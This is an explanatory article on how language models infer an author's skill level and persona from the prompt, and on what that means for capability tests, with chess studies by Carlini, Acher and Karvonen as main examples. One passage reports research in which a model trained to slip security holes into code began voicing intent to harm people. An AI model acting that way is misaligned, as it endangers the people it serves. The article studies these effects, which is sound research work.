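# How language models take their skill level and character from the prompt, and what this does to capability tests

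## How a text predictor estimates who is writing

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A program picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Repeating this can produce an essay, a computer program or a game of chess. The context is all the text the network receives before a given step, including earlier turns of a conversation.

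Language models learn from text produced at very different levels of skill, including chess games between grandmasters and between children, careful code, and code that fails on the first unusual input. To predict this mixture well, a model has to infer from the context what sort of text it is continuing. The quality of its output can therefore depend on the quality of the text before it. A test prompt is also context, so a low score may mean that the model can't do the task, or only that the prompt looked like the start of poor work.

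### Why good prediction includes bad work

In pretraining, developers run the network over an enormous collection of documents and adjust its parameters so that it gives more probability to the token that actually came next. The result is called a base model. In post-training they train it further, mostly on dialogues between a user and an assistant, until it answers the way they want. To make a reasoning model, they also train it to write out intermediate thinking before the answer.

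The usual penalty in pretraining is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that came next. There is no separate reward for being right. Suppose that in one chess position 70% of the players in the training data found the sound move and 30% gave away their queen. A network that assigns 0.99 to the sound move and 0.01 to the blunder gets an average penalty of 1.39. One that assigns 0.70 and 0.30 gets 0.61, the lowest possible. If the context separates masters from beginners, the best prediction does too. It gives nearly all the probability to the sound move in a master's game, and a fair amount to the blunder in a beginner's. In the same way, a perfect predictor of human text would reproduce weak work as faithfully as strong work, in the contexts where each occurs.

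*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that base models can write high-quality code but often write worse code, because high-quality code is not always the most probable text. Capability here means what a model can do under the conditions that bring out its best work, while performance means what it does under one given prompt and test procedure. Elicitation is the attempt to bring performance close to capability through prompting, tools or training.

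TruthfulQA is a set of questions that Lin, Hilton and Evans wrote so that the most common answer on the internet is wrong. With a neutral prompt, the larger models they tested gave wrong answers more often than the smaller ones. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) considers two explanations: either the models could not tell true answers from false ones and sampled from what people say, or they could, but the neutral prompt did not call for truth. Lin, Hilton and Evans had also tried other prompts, none of which gave any information about the test questions. When the prompt attributed the answers to a Professor Smith who had thought carefully, the share of truthful answers rose from roughly 38% to 58%. When it contained conspiracy theories and pseudoscience, the share fell below 20%. Some of the errors therefore came from the prompt rather than from a lack of ability. The 42%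 of answers that were still wrong with the Professor Smith prompt may reflect a lack of ability, since Andreas points to gaps in what the models know and in how well they relate facts to goals.

Professor Smith is a persona, a character whose knowledge, skill and manner the model's output takes on. That prompt described him explicitly, while the conspiracy prompt gave examples and the models produced more text like them. The second case is implicit persona adoption, in which a model takes on the character or skill level implied by the context without being instructed to. Level inference is the part of this process that concerns skill, in which the model estimates from the context how competent the continuation should be.

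### The formula

Let z stand for a type of author, say a strong player or a weak one. The probability of the next token is then a weighted average over the types:

P(next | context) = Σ_z P(next | context, z) × P(z | context)

The first factor on the right is the probability that an author of type z, at this point in this text, would write that token. The second is the probability that the author is of type z, given the text so far. Bayes' rule supplies the second factor:

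P(z | context) = P(context | z) × P(z) / P(context)

Here P(z) is the prior, the share of type-z authors in the training data. P(context | z) is the probability that an author of that type would produce this text. Dividing by P(context) only makes the probabilities add up to one. Each new token in the context changes the probability of each author type, which changes the next prediction.

The formula is adapted from *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* by Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), with the author replacing what they call a "concept". A concept is a hidden property that holds a document together, such as the habit of putting nationality after the name in short biographies. They wanted to explain why a model that reads "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" continues "Marie Curie was" with "Polish", although nobody trained it to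 learn from examples. They proved that the weight of every wrong concept shrinks towards zero as examples accumulate, provided the concepts differ enough from one another. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, credits them with the first Bayesian interpretation of in-context learning.

They also trained small networks on artificial text made from five concepts. The networks were more accurate when the prompt contained more examples or longer ones. Networks trained on text from a single concept learned nothing from the examples, as expected if learning from examples consists of telling concepts apart.

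Andreas argues that a model predicting the next word can infer properties of the agent likely to have produced the context, and that these properties then shape what the model writes. To demonstrate this, he built a toy encyclopedia in which a third of the authors believed one set of propositions, a third believed another, and a third believed both. He trained a small network on 10,000 articles without author labels. A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads one property from a network's internal activations, identified the type of author from the fifth token with 98% accuracy. If each token is one proposition and the two sets are equally large and share nothing, an ideal Bayesian would also score about 98%, because it would err only when a believer in both sets happened to draw all five propositions from the same one. Andreas then set the network's starting state to the average for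 the first type of author, and 89% of the samples were that type's propositions.

He found the same pattern in a network that Radford and colleagues had trained on 82 million Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked with 92% accuracy whether a review was favourable, and they could make the network write favourable or hostile reviews by fixing that neuron's value.

The pseudonymous writer janus described language models similarly in "Simulators", a 2022 essay that circulated among AI safety researchers. The essay compares the model to a simulator and the characters in its text to the things simulated, so no single character is "the AI". None of these early works measured skill. Andreas's cases concern beliefs, attitudes and aims, and the finding that a chess model forms an internal estimate of player skill came later.

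Much of the formula is idealised. Xie and colleagues assume that the network fits its training data exactly and that the concept behind the prompt appears in that data. When they tried prompts built from concepts absent from the training data, the network failed to learn from the examples. A context unlike anything an author in the training data would produce may therefore give no usable estimate of who is writing. Reordering the same four examples also changed their small networks' accuracy by 10 to 40%, which is hard to reconcile with the orderly inference the formula describes.

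More directly, *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that language models violate the martingale property. For data whose order carries no information, this property requires, roughly, that a forecast not drift on average as the forecaster takes in data drawn from its own forecasts. Every Bayesian learner satisfies it, so the researchers who reported the violations conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. The formula still describes ideal prediction. Real networks approximate it to some degree, which has to be measured by experiment.

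### When the other player's blunders matter

Chess is a convenient example because two people write the record of a game. Suppose a model plays one side and the opponent blunders three moves in a row. Whether this should lower the quality of the model's own moves depends on who plays whom in the training data.

The numbers in this example are invented but plausible. Both players are strong in 70% of games, both are weak in 20%, and each mixed pairing accounts for 5%, so the model's own side is strong with probability 0.75. A strong player blunders on 5% of moves and a weak one on 30%. For simplicity, each move is independent of the others once the players' levels are fixed. The chance of three blunders in a row is therefore 0.05³, or 0.000125, for a strong opponent and 0.30³, or 0.027, for a weak one. Multiplying each pairing's prior by the chance for its opponent, then rescaling so the results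 sum to 1, gives the last column.

| Own side | Opponent | Prior | Chance of three blunders | After three blunders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| strong | strong | 0.70 | 0.000125 | 0.013 |
| weak | weak | 0.20 | 0.027 | 0.789 |
| strong | weak | 0.05 | 0.027 | 0.197 |
| weak | strong | 0.05 | 0.000125 | 0.001 |

The probability that one's own side is strong has dropped from 0.75 to about 0.21, although that side has made no mistakes. Most of the drop comes from the opponent's first blunder, which lowers the probability to 0.44. The probability cannot fall below 0.20 however many times the opponent blunders, because one in five weak players in this imaginary database faces a strong one. If strong players find the best move 70% of the time and weak players 30%, the drop to 0.21 lowers the expected rate of best moves from 0.60 to about 0.38.

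If the players were paired at random, so that their levels were independent, and everything else stayed the same, three blunders would still make the opponent almost certainly weak, with probability 0.986 in both versions. But the blunders would not change the estimates for the other player, whose probability of being strong would stay at 0.75 and whose rate of best moves would stay at 0.60. One player's blunders affect the prediction for the other only when their levels are correlated. Levels are probably strongly correlated in real databases, because clubs and websites tend to match players of similar strength. The correlation varies in other kinds of text. The two halves of a source file usually share an author, so bugs in the first half are evidence about the second, whereas on a help forum an expert often answers a beginner's question.

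The earlier moves by the model's own side are also evidence of that side's skill. A strong player makes three moves without a blunder with probability 0.86, and a weak player with probability 0.34. If the model's side has done so, the same calculation raises the probability that its player is strong from 0.21 back to 0.40.

The rate of 0.38 applies if the program samples moves in proportion to their probabilities. If it always plays the most probable move, the loss may disappear, because weak players who miss the best move are spread across many inferior moves, so the best move can still be the most common. The loss returns in positions where most weak players make the same mistake.

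### What post-training does to the cast of characters

All this describes a base model, but most people use models that have been through post-training. Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an account of that step in February 2026. According to their persona selection model, a network learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional ones and robots from films. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, and users talk mainly with that character. Marks and colleagues don't claim the idea is original, and they list Andreas and janus among those who had it earlier.

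In terms of the formula, post-training moves the weights P(z | context) towards Assistant-like authors. A strict version of this account treats each training example as evidence about the author, just as a blunder is evidence about a player. Marks and colleagues think that version is somewhat too strong. *R²A* (2026), a paper on learning which persona suits a task, writes a similar split as persona selection multiplied by persona realization, and its equation does not require the two to be separate parts of the network. The split helps interpret test results because a poor answer can come from either factor. Marks and colleagues give the example of a character in a story who claims that water boils at 50°C. The author may know better and want the character to be wrong, or may believe the claim. The text is the same in both cases, but only the first is a matter of level inference.

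Some of the evidence comes from side effects of training. Betley and colleagues trained a model to slip security holes into code, and it then produced statements about harming people in conversations unrelated to code. Marks and colleagues explain this by noting that someone who writes such code unasked is more likely than average to be malicious. The wider effect went away when the training prompts openly requested insecure code, as we would expect if the request removes the evidence of malice.

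Other evidence comes from inside the networks. Lu and colleagues found a direction in the activations that tracks how Assistant-like the current character is. The same direction exists in the corresponding base models, where it appears to represent helpful, professional humans. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that probes for emotion work as well on base models as on their post-trained versions.

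Much of this was known before the account had a name, and fitting old results is easier than predicting new ones. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) come closer to a test in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*. If post-training only draws out characters that already exist, the base model should contain traces of them. They took snapshots of OLMo-3, an open model, at 17 points in its pretraining. For each snapshot, they compared the average activations in text that displayed a trait with those in text that displayed its opposite. The difference is a steering vector, which can be added to the activations to strengthen the trait. Usable vectors existed after 0.22% of pretraining, and vectors from early snapshots still steered the finished assistant. However, they tested evil, sycophancy, rudeness and humour, but not competence, and they concede that the field has no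 precise definition of "persona".

Post-training seems to change the strength of persona effects by a different amount for each trait, at the least, although earlier work concluded that it only makes a persona's effect stronger or weaker overall. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) compares the strength of persona effects before and after training, and finds that a model can become more responsive to personas overall while becoming less responsive to a particular attribute. Separate adjustments for each attribute and task predicted the effects on new questions better than one common factor did, most clearly in OLMo-3. Researchers therefore can't predict a persona's effect on the assistant just by measuring its effect on the base model and scaling it up or down.

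A persona can be present without showing in behaviour before post-training. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) built desired values into a persona from the start of pretraining. At the end of that stage, the model scored 52.1% on a test of those values and an ordinary model scored 49.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. Most of the gap between the two models appeared only after post-training.

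In *The persona selection model*, a short summary for general readers, Anthropic says it is less confident about whether the account is complete and whether it will continue to hold. Some data support the doubt about completeness. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text, in the user's voice, in which a coin toss decides between a harmless probability problem and a program for poisoning a city's water. The model continued with the outcome that led to the harmless task 88% of the time and with the harmful one 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, the base model mostly stayed near even odds. A pure predictor has no reason to favour either side of a coin, and the text was in the user's turn, not the Assistant's. Marks and colleagues suggest explanations that could fit the account, such as the Assistant's traits influencing everything the network writes, but they do not claim to know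 the cause.

Whether post-training only elicits existing skills or also teaches new ones is a harder question for capability tests, and the evidence Marks and colleagues cite is mixed. Guo and colleagues found that models struggle to learn encryption schemes that are rare in pretraining data. But when Donoway and colleagues fine-tuned small models on difficult chess puzzles, the models appeared to acquire the ability from scratch. If they did, the base models played poorly because they lacked the ability, and changing their persona would not have helped.

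The more post-training can teach an assistant, the less the assistant has to resemble any character from pretraining. Marks and colleagues expect this risk to grow as developers spend more on post-training. Post-training grew substantially during 2025, and they had not found the account of assistants as pretraining characters any less useful that year, though they call this an intuitive judgement. They think it plausible that the account could become much less useful.

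## GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct: the same chess position reached by sensible and by absurd moves

In September 2023 OpenAI released GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model that continues a given text instead of answering in a chat. Within days people discovered that it could play chess about as well as a skilled amateur. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, tested it that same week and published the results in *Playing chess with large language models* (2023). He found that the model's success on a chess problem depended on the moves that had led to the position, even though those moves didn't affect the solution. He offered two explanations, only one of which involves level inference.

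*OpenAI API Shutdown Dates 2026*, a third-party list, gives 28 September 2026 as the withdrawal date for GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. OpenAI never published the model's weights, so outsiders could study its moves but not its internal activations.

### Playing chess by continuing a record

Chess players usually store games in Portable Game Notation (PGN), a plain-text format. A PGN file starts with a header, which can give the players' names and ratings, the event and the result, and then lists the moves in order. In "1. e4 e5 2. Ke2", White moves a pawn to the square e4, Black moves a pawn to e5, and White moves the king to e2. The record never shows the board, so a language model has to infer the position from the moves.

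The ratings are usually Elo ratings, which measure playing strength from results. Only the gap between two players matters. If one player's rating is higher by d points, that player's expected score per game, with a win worth 1 and a draw worth ½, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A rating lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. *ChessGPT* (2023), a paper on training language models on chess, puts professional players between 2000 and 2800. It also notes that the ratings in a game's header may indicate the players' relative strength. The header, like the moves, gives a text predictor evidence about who is playing.

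Carlini had the model play by giving it an unfinished PGN record to continue. His header named Garry Kasparov as White and Magnus Carlsen as Black, with ratings of 2900 and 2800, and gave the result as a draw. When the record stopped after 1. e4, the model wrote e5. Carlini's program then added the opponent's next move and sent the whole record back for the model's next move. After at least a few thousand moves, the model had not produced an illegal one. It came closest in a game where the opponent castled kingside, which PGN writes as O-O. Carlini had left out the space after the move, so the model continued the text with "-O", which changed the opponent's move to queenside castling.

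Carlini then kept the famous names and high ratings but began the game with 1. e4 e5 2. Ke2. This is the Bongcloud Attack, a joke opening that exposes White's king for no benefit. The model answered 2...Ke7, which is just as bad, when Black does best to ignore the joke and bring out the pieces. Carlini guessed that people who play the Bongcloud are seldom serious and that their opponents tend to copy it, as happened in a game between Carlsen himself and the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura. The likely continuation was a terrible move, and the model produced it. This is good evidence that the model was predicting a game record and not trying to win. It is poor evidence that the model inferred a low skill level, because two of the best players in the world have played these moves and the context suggested a joke rather than a game between beginners.

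Mathieu Acher's blog post *Debunking the Chessboard* gives another example, from 439 games the model played against Stockfish, a strong chess program set to reduced strength. In 49 of these games, the model wrote "1-0", the PGN code for a White win, instead of a move. It was playing Black in all but one of the 49. Acher checked 48 of the positions with Stockfish, and in 44 of them one side had a forced checkmate or a large advantage. PGN records often stop at such points because the loser has resigned. Acher had to count each of these outputs as an illegal move.

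### One board, two histories

For his main test, Carlini used puzzles from Lichess, a free chess website. Each puzzle gives a position from a real game and asks for a short sequence of best moves. Its rating roughly reflects how often people solve it. The puzzle file describes only the board, but the model played well only when it had the full game, so Carlini looked up the original games and ended up with several thousand puzzles with known histories. The model passed a puzzle only if it found every move. It solved one rated 2600 and failed some trivial ones.

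He then used a program called proofgame, which takes a position and constructs a legal sequence of moves that ends in it. The resulting moves are absurd. In his example, a player loses the queen to a pawn while trying to promote a pawn to a knight, and then gives the knight away too. The final board is identical to the one from the real game. The model was only half as good at solving the puzzles when given these implausible histories.

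The design is strong because the best move in chess depends almost entirely on the position. Earlier moves matter only for a few rules, such as whether a king may still castle. A conventional chess engine given the board would choose the same move regardless of how the position arose. Each puzzle was therefore its own control, since its solution and difficulty stayed the same and only the preceding text changed.

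*When fine-tuning fails to elicit GPT-3.5's chess abilities* (2024), a post first published as *fine tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation*, reports a comparison without this control. It tested gpt-3.5-turbo, the chat model from the same family, which was markedly better at finding the best next move in games between players rated 1800 or more on Lichess than in games between players rated below 1400. This would happen if the model inferred the players' level and played to match it, but weak players also reach different positions from strong ones, and those positions may be harder.

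The size of Carlini's effect is easier to judge in rating points. Suppose the absurd history halved the model's success rate on puzzles of some rating from 60% to 30%, to use invented figures. If we treat each puzzle as an opponent and apply the Elo formula, the model has lost about 220 points. It would then score 22% against an opponent it used to match evenly.

### Weak players or a lost board

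Carlini's first explanation was that the model might be adapting to the skill of its opponent. Strange moves would make it more likely that the record came from a game between two low-rated players, so the model would predict the moves such players make. His alternative was that the strange moves had disrupted the model's reconstruction of the board from the move list. With errors in the position, it would play worse whatever skill level it was imitating.

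The drop he measured is expected under both accounts. The absurd histories made the players look incompetent and also made the text unlike any normal game, so his comparison cannot separate the two effects. Counting illegal moves separately from legal but wrong ones would have given some further evidence, but he scored both as failures. A model that has lost track of the board should make more illegal moves, while one that imitates weak players should mostly make legal but poor ones. Even separate counts would not settle the question, because a model that misplaces one piece in its reconstruction of the board can still choose a legal move.

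Acher started 73 games with ten random moves before the model and Stockfish took over, and the model made an illegal move in only two of them. In his 439 games with normal openings, it made eight comparable errors, leaving aside the "1-0" endings and slips of notation. The rates are 2.7% and 1.8%, too close to tell apart with so few errors. This is some indirect evidence against the idea that strange moves make the model lose track of the board. But ten random moves disturb a game less than having proofgame build all of it. Acher also couldn't measure how well the model played after the random moves, because they tended to leave one side with a clear advantage.

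The idea that the model inferred weak players also has a problem, because weak players don't play like this either. A beginner may lose a queen to a pawn, but hardly anyone plays a whole game of such moves, so in the formula from the previous section, the probability of the game record would be tiny for every type of author. The estimate could still shift towards weak players, since only the ratio between those probabilities matters. But a real network might not calculate that ratio well for text so far from its training data, just as the small networks of Xie and colleagues failed on unfamiliar concepts.

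Carlini wrote about the opponent's skill, but his move histories contained absurd moves by both sides. They therefore included direct evidence that the model's own side was weak, even without assuming that players tend to face opponents of similar strength. We cannot tell from Carlini's result what the model would do if its own earlier moves were sound and only the opponent's were bad.

Acher also tested the model against a program that chose its moves at random. The model produced no illegal output in 45 of the 61 games, and it won 44 of those and drew one. Most of the illegal outputs were pawn promotions that failed to name the new piece. But an opponent this weak would probably also lose to a player a few hundred rating points below the model's usual strength, so a moderate drop in the model's level would not have shown up in the score.

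To choose between the two explanations, a researcher would have to look inside a model and measure separately what it has stored about the board and about the players' skill. A small chess model with open weights made this possible.

### Ratings in the header and other prompts

If the model estimates skill from context, a header with high ratings should help it play better. Carlini remarked that the names and ratings did not matter much, but said he had not run a controlled test. Acher came closer to one by changing the header for 99 games. His usual header announced a world championship match between Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi, rated 2885 and 2812. The replacement described an ordinary tournament, with scrambled names and ratings of 2737 and 2612. The model played at almost the same level with both, about 1752 with the altered header and 1742 with the original. But both headers describe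 elite players. Acher did not try a header with ratings of 900, where the effect should be largest if the model infers skill from context.

He also made the comparison only at temperature 0, where the program always takes the most probable token. This can hide a lower inferred skill level (see the previous section). At temperature 0.8, where the program sometimes takes less probable tokens, the model's estimated rating fell to 1519.

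Headers may also have small effects even if the model does infer the players' skill level, because the moves themselves are strong evidence of it. If strong players blunder on 5% of moves and weak ones on 30%, as in the earlier example, each move without a blunder multiplies the odds that a player is strong by about 1.36, and twenty such moves multiply them by roughly 450. By the middle of a well-played game, the header therefore adds little. A blunder is even stronger evidence, since it multiplies the odds that the player is weak by six. Four blunders would outweigh a header that had made a strong player a thousand times more likely than a weak one.

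Other changes to the prompt made much more difference, mostly in chat models. In *fine tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation*, the prompt for gpt-3.5-turbo began by telling it to act as a chess tutor and suggest moves at a 2000 Elo level. Deleting the Elo level changed very little. Repeating the task at the end of the user's message greatly improved the results, and adding three sample moves made them much worse, perhaps partly because one was in incorrect notation. Among the prompts that nearly always produced something in the form of a chess move, the rate of illegal moves ranged from about 5% to just over 25%. The rate for GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, which received a PGN record, was no more than 0.25%.

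By November 2024 the blogger Dynomight had played 13 models against Stockfish on its lowest setting. The forum post *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess* reports that GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct did far better than all the others. Dynomight then found ways to improve the play of GPT-4o, a newer chat model, as the programmer Simon Willison described in his link blog for *21st November 2024*. Giving the model three full examples, each with a list of moves and a valid reply, helped a great deal. So did telling it to repeat all the previous moves before giving its own. Neither change tells the model to play like a stronger player. Repeating the moves probably helps it reconstruct the board, and also makes the answer look more like an ordinary game record. Much of these models' apparent weakness at chess therefore seems to have come from the format of the prompt.

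### Which players the model could have learned from

A model can only imitate weak players if it has seen their games. Carlini had speculated that the model played well because most chess games posted online are of high quality. Three months later, OpenAI researchers disclosed in an appendix to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) that the company had included PGN chess games in GPT-4's pretraining data only if the players were rated 1800 or higher. They also noted that these games contain the moves people played, which were not always the best ones.

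The statement is about GPT-4, and OpenAI has not said whether it trained GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct on the same filtered games. Willison and others have nevertheless used the filter to explain why only OpenAI's models were good at chess at the time. If the filter applied, it removed most games by beginners, whom the model would be imitating under Carlini's first explanation. Some of those games could still have been in the training data, in forum posts or lessons from elsewhere on the web.

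The filter would still have left a wide range of skill. A player rated 2800 has an expected score of 0.997 against one rated 1800, so distinguishing between levels should help a model trained on such games predict their moves. The model could also play below 1800. Acher put GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct at around 1750 when its header described players rated above 2800, about a thousand points below the players it was meant to imitate. An imitation of an 1800 player would presumably fall short too, though nobody has measured by how much.

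## Chess-GPT: finding and changing the model's estimate of player skill

Carlini couldn't tell whether GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct had inferred weak players from his absurd game histories or had lost track of the board. The same model's chess prompted Adam Karvonen, an independent researcher, to train small open models, as he explains in *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* (2024). Because he had access to their activations, he could measure what they had stored about the board and about the players separately. His full study, *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024), found that networks trained only to predict the next character of a game record form an internal representation of the board and an estimate of the players' skill. Random opening moves made the networks play much worse, and Karvonen restored about half of the lost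 performance by shifting the activations in the direction that separates strong players from weak ones.

### Learning chess one character at a time

Karvonen downloaded 16 million games from Lichess and trained two networks on them from scratch. The smaller has 8 layers and 25 million parameters, and the larger has 16 layers and 50 million. Each token is a single character. The training text contained only move lists such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", without names or ratings, so only the moves carried information about who was playing. Neither network received the rules of chess or any post-training.

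Both models still learned the rules. The larger one makes a legal move 99.8% of the time and the smaller one 99.6%. In a sample of 100 model games, every game had departed from the training data by the tenth turn, so the models were not reciting memorized games. Both are small by current standards. *CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026) describes a chess transformer with 210 million parameters, trained on more than a billion games.

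### Reading the board and the players' level

A transformer, the type of network used here, passes a list of numbers called the residual stream from layer to layer, and each layer adds its result to those numbers. In Chess-GPT the list has 512 numbers and is written x below. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and sums the products to get a score. Training the probe changes only these weights, not the network. A weighted sum is too simple to compute a chess position from the moves, so if the probe succeeds, the network must have already done most of that computation.

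Karvonen trained a probe for each of the 64 squares to predict which piece, if any, stood there. In games from outside the training data, the best probes on the larger model identified the contents of 99.6% of squares correctly. Probes on a network of the same shape with random weights reached 74.7%, but at least half the squares are empty at any point in a game, so always guessing "empty" would score at least 50%.

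The skill probe has one set of weights for low-rated players and another for high-rated ones. If p is the high-skill set minus the low-skill set, and we leave out any constant term, the probe's estimate is

P(high skill) = 1 / (1 + e^(−p·x))

where p·x is the sum of the 512 products. Karvonen took the labels from the Lichess ratings, which the network had never seen. At first he asked the probe for White's exact rating between turns 25 and 35. Its average error was 150 points, against 215 for a probe on an untrained network. Most of the players were rated between 1550 and 1900, and it is hard to tell a 1700 from a 1900 by their moves. He therefore switched to an easier question, whether White was rated below 1550 or above 2050. On the larger model the probe was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% on an untrained network. The figures for the smaller model were 88.6% and 70.2%.

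The skill probe's high accuracy depends partly on leaving out players in the middle of the skill range, who are the majority. But training clearly gave the network information about skill that a random network does not supply in the same form. In the larger model, the board probes reach their full accuracy around layer 12, while the skill probe is most accurate at the last layer. Karvonen guesses that the network computes the board and some candidate moves in parallel with its estimate of skill, and that this estimate affects the choice of move near the end.

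### How much one game reveals

Programs built for the task show how precisely a chess player's skill can be estimated. Omori and Tadepalli (2024), in *Chess Rating Estimation from Moves and Clock Times Using a CNN-LSTM*, trained a network to estimate ratings from one Lichess game. Its mean error was 239 points from the moves alone and 182 when it also had the clock times. Giving every player the average rating would have given an error of 346. In one very fast game, however, the network estimated both players' ratings at about 1460, when their real ratings were 2922 and 3163.

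Telling neighbouring levels apart takes many games. *Policies of Multiple Skill Levels for Better Strength Estimation in Games* (Kuboki, Ogawa and colleagues, 2025) divided chess players into eight groups, each 200 points wide. From one game, its method picked the right group 32% of the time, and either the right group or one next to it 79% of the time. It picked the right group 59% of the time with five games and 86% with twenty. At about 33 moves per player per game, the average in Badanin's collection, twenty games contain about 660 of the player's moves. An earlier method, from *Strength Estimation and Human-Like Strength Adjustment in Games* (Chen, Shih and Wu, 2025), needed 26 games to pass 80%.

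The opening moves of a chess game can indicate the players' skill. In *Predicting Human Chess Moves*, Zhong, Huang and Greenberg (2025) used simple models that look only at short runs of moves, without any information about the board. From the first eight moves by each player, the models identified the correct skill level out of seven 31.7% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. With fifty moves by each player, accuracy fell to 26.8%.

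With a single game in its context, a model can therefore distinguish a beginner from an expert, but can barely distinguish a decent club player from a slightly better one. Small differences in how well a game seems to be played should change its predictions little. A run of random moves is much stronger evidence, because hardly any human plays like that.

### Changing the estimate

A successful probe shows that information is present in a network, but the network may make no use of it. To find out, Karvonen changed the activations during play and watched what happened to the chess. He used a steering vector, which he added to the residual stream at several layers:

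x' = x + αp

The number α sets the strength of the push, and a negative α pushes towards low skill. When p comes from the probe, a positive α must raise the probe's reading, because p·x' equals p·x plus α times the squared length of p. An experiment is needed to find out whether the moves also improve.

He also computed p by averaging the activations over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak ones, then subtracting the weak average from the strong. This method, called contrastive activations, worked slightly better than the probe for raising the level of play, and he used it for his main figures. Too small an α had no effect and too large an α made the model produce random characters, so he kept to settings at which more than 98% of moves stayed legal.

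### Twenty random moves

In his earlier work, Karvonen had noticed that the model did badly when he began games with 20 random moves, ten by each side. In *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, a blog post on the experiments, he suggested that this was because players who open with random moves are probably not very good, so a model that predicts well should predict weak but legal moves for the rest of the game. The skill probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 games with random starts as low-skill.

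He then had the models play Stockfish 16 at level 0, the engine's weakest setting, which he estimates at about 1300 Elo. Each figure below comes from 5,000 games, and a draw counts as half a win.

| Model | Start of game | Unchanged | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million parameters | normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 50 million parameters | 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
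| 25 million parameters | normal | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 25 million parameters | 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

The best evidence here for level inference is that adding the vector gained the larger model 26.5 percentage points after a random start but only 2.7 after a normal one. If the vector corrects a mistaken estimate of the players' skill, it should help mainly where the estimate is wrong, whereas we would expect a vector that simply made the network better at chess to help in both cases. Karvonen attributes the small gain in normal games to the training data, in which the average rating was 1690. That is above the level the model can reach, so it already has to play its best chess to predict a typical player.

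One weakness in the comparison is that he reports the best settings he found and lists only one per model for adding the vector. If he chose that setting by its results on random starts, another might have helped more in normal games.

Random moves can also give one player a winning position by luck, which would move the win rate in every match towards 50%. Luck can't explain the fall from 69.6% to 16.7%, because 16.7% is far below 50%, but it would affect how much recovery is possible. If luck limited even a fully restored model to 60%, then the rise from 16.7% to 43.2% would be 61% of the possible recovery.

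After a reader of his forum post raised this objection, he tested it with Stockfish alone. Level 2 scored 81.2% against level 0 both from the normal starting position and after 20 random moves, with a margin of error of about one point. After 40 random moves it scored 77.9%. When level 15 played level 9, the stronger side's score rose from 65.5% to 72.8% after 20 random moves. Random starts therefore do not by themselves narrow a skill gap, at least between these Stockfish levels. He noted that the stronger side always played White, and that a random position may favour whoever moves first, which could have hidden some narrowing.

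### The half that did not come back

The random start lowered the larger model's win rate by 52.9 percentage points, and adding the vector restored 26.5 of them, or 50%. The smaller model's win rate fell by 33.9 points and recovered 15.6, or 46%. Percentages understate differences near the ends of the scale. By the Elo formula, the larger model fell by about 423 rating points and regained 232, while the smaller one fell by 289 and regained 155, so both recovered a little over half of the loss.

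Karvonen noted that the vector multiplied the larger model's win rate by 2.6 and the smaller one's by 2, and suggested that the larger model may have more hidden ability. The recovered shares give little support to this, since the larger model gained more mainly because it had lost more.

He offers two explanations for the missing half. The models may be poor at handling games so unlike their training data, or they may have more ability that a better intervention would bring out. The vector is crude, since it adds the same numbers at every character of every game and he derived it from the middle of ordinary games between humans. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence that such vectors affect some inputs strongly, have no effect or the opposite of the intended effect on others, and often work poorly on unfamiliar prompts.

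Part of the loss may also be real inability. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) tested a transformer with 270 million parameters on positions unlike those it had learned from. The model found good moves in unusual puzzles. In Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row, it adapted its strategy to some extent but remained weaker than programs that search through possible continuations. Stockfish, one such program, reads only the current board, so a strange game history doesn't affect its play, but it probably does weaken the play of a far smaller network that has to reconstruct the board from that history.

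So we can't conclude from this result that half the effect comes from the model's estimate of the players' level and half from inability. A better vector might recover more, and some of what this one recovered might be unrelated to the players' level.

### Other ways the vector could have helped

The 99.4% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The probe was trained on the middle of real games and could only classify players as rated below 1550 or above 2050, even when a game resembled neither group. If random moves shift all the activations in the same direction, the probe may put nearly every game in the same class whether or not the network represents the players as weak.

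Probes often do worse on unfamiliar data. *Latent Undertow* (2026) tested probes on a much larger language model, using a measure on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The probes scored 0.998 on familiar kinds of data, but the best average on datasets left out of training was 0.918. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) studied probes that detect wrong answers and found that, on unfamiliar data, the activations still contained the information but represented it differently. A network trained on human games also may not treat random moves as weak ones. Chen and colleagues had to add an artificial lowest rank to their strength estimator, with random moves as its examples, to handle play outside the human range.

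The steering result doesn't depend on the probe, because the better vector was computed from average activations. But the difference between those averages reflects every difference between strong and weak players' games, including the openings and kinds of position. Strong players' games are also more orderly, so adding the vector might move the activations back towards those of a normal game and help the network keep track of the board. That would fit the large gain after random starts and the small gain in normal games, even if the model's estimate of skill didn't change.

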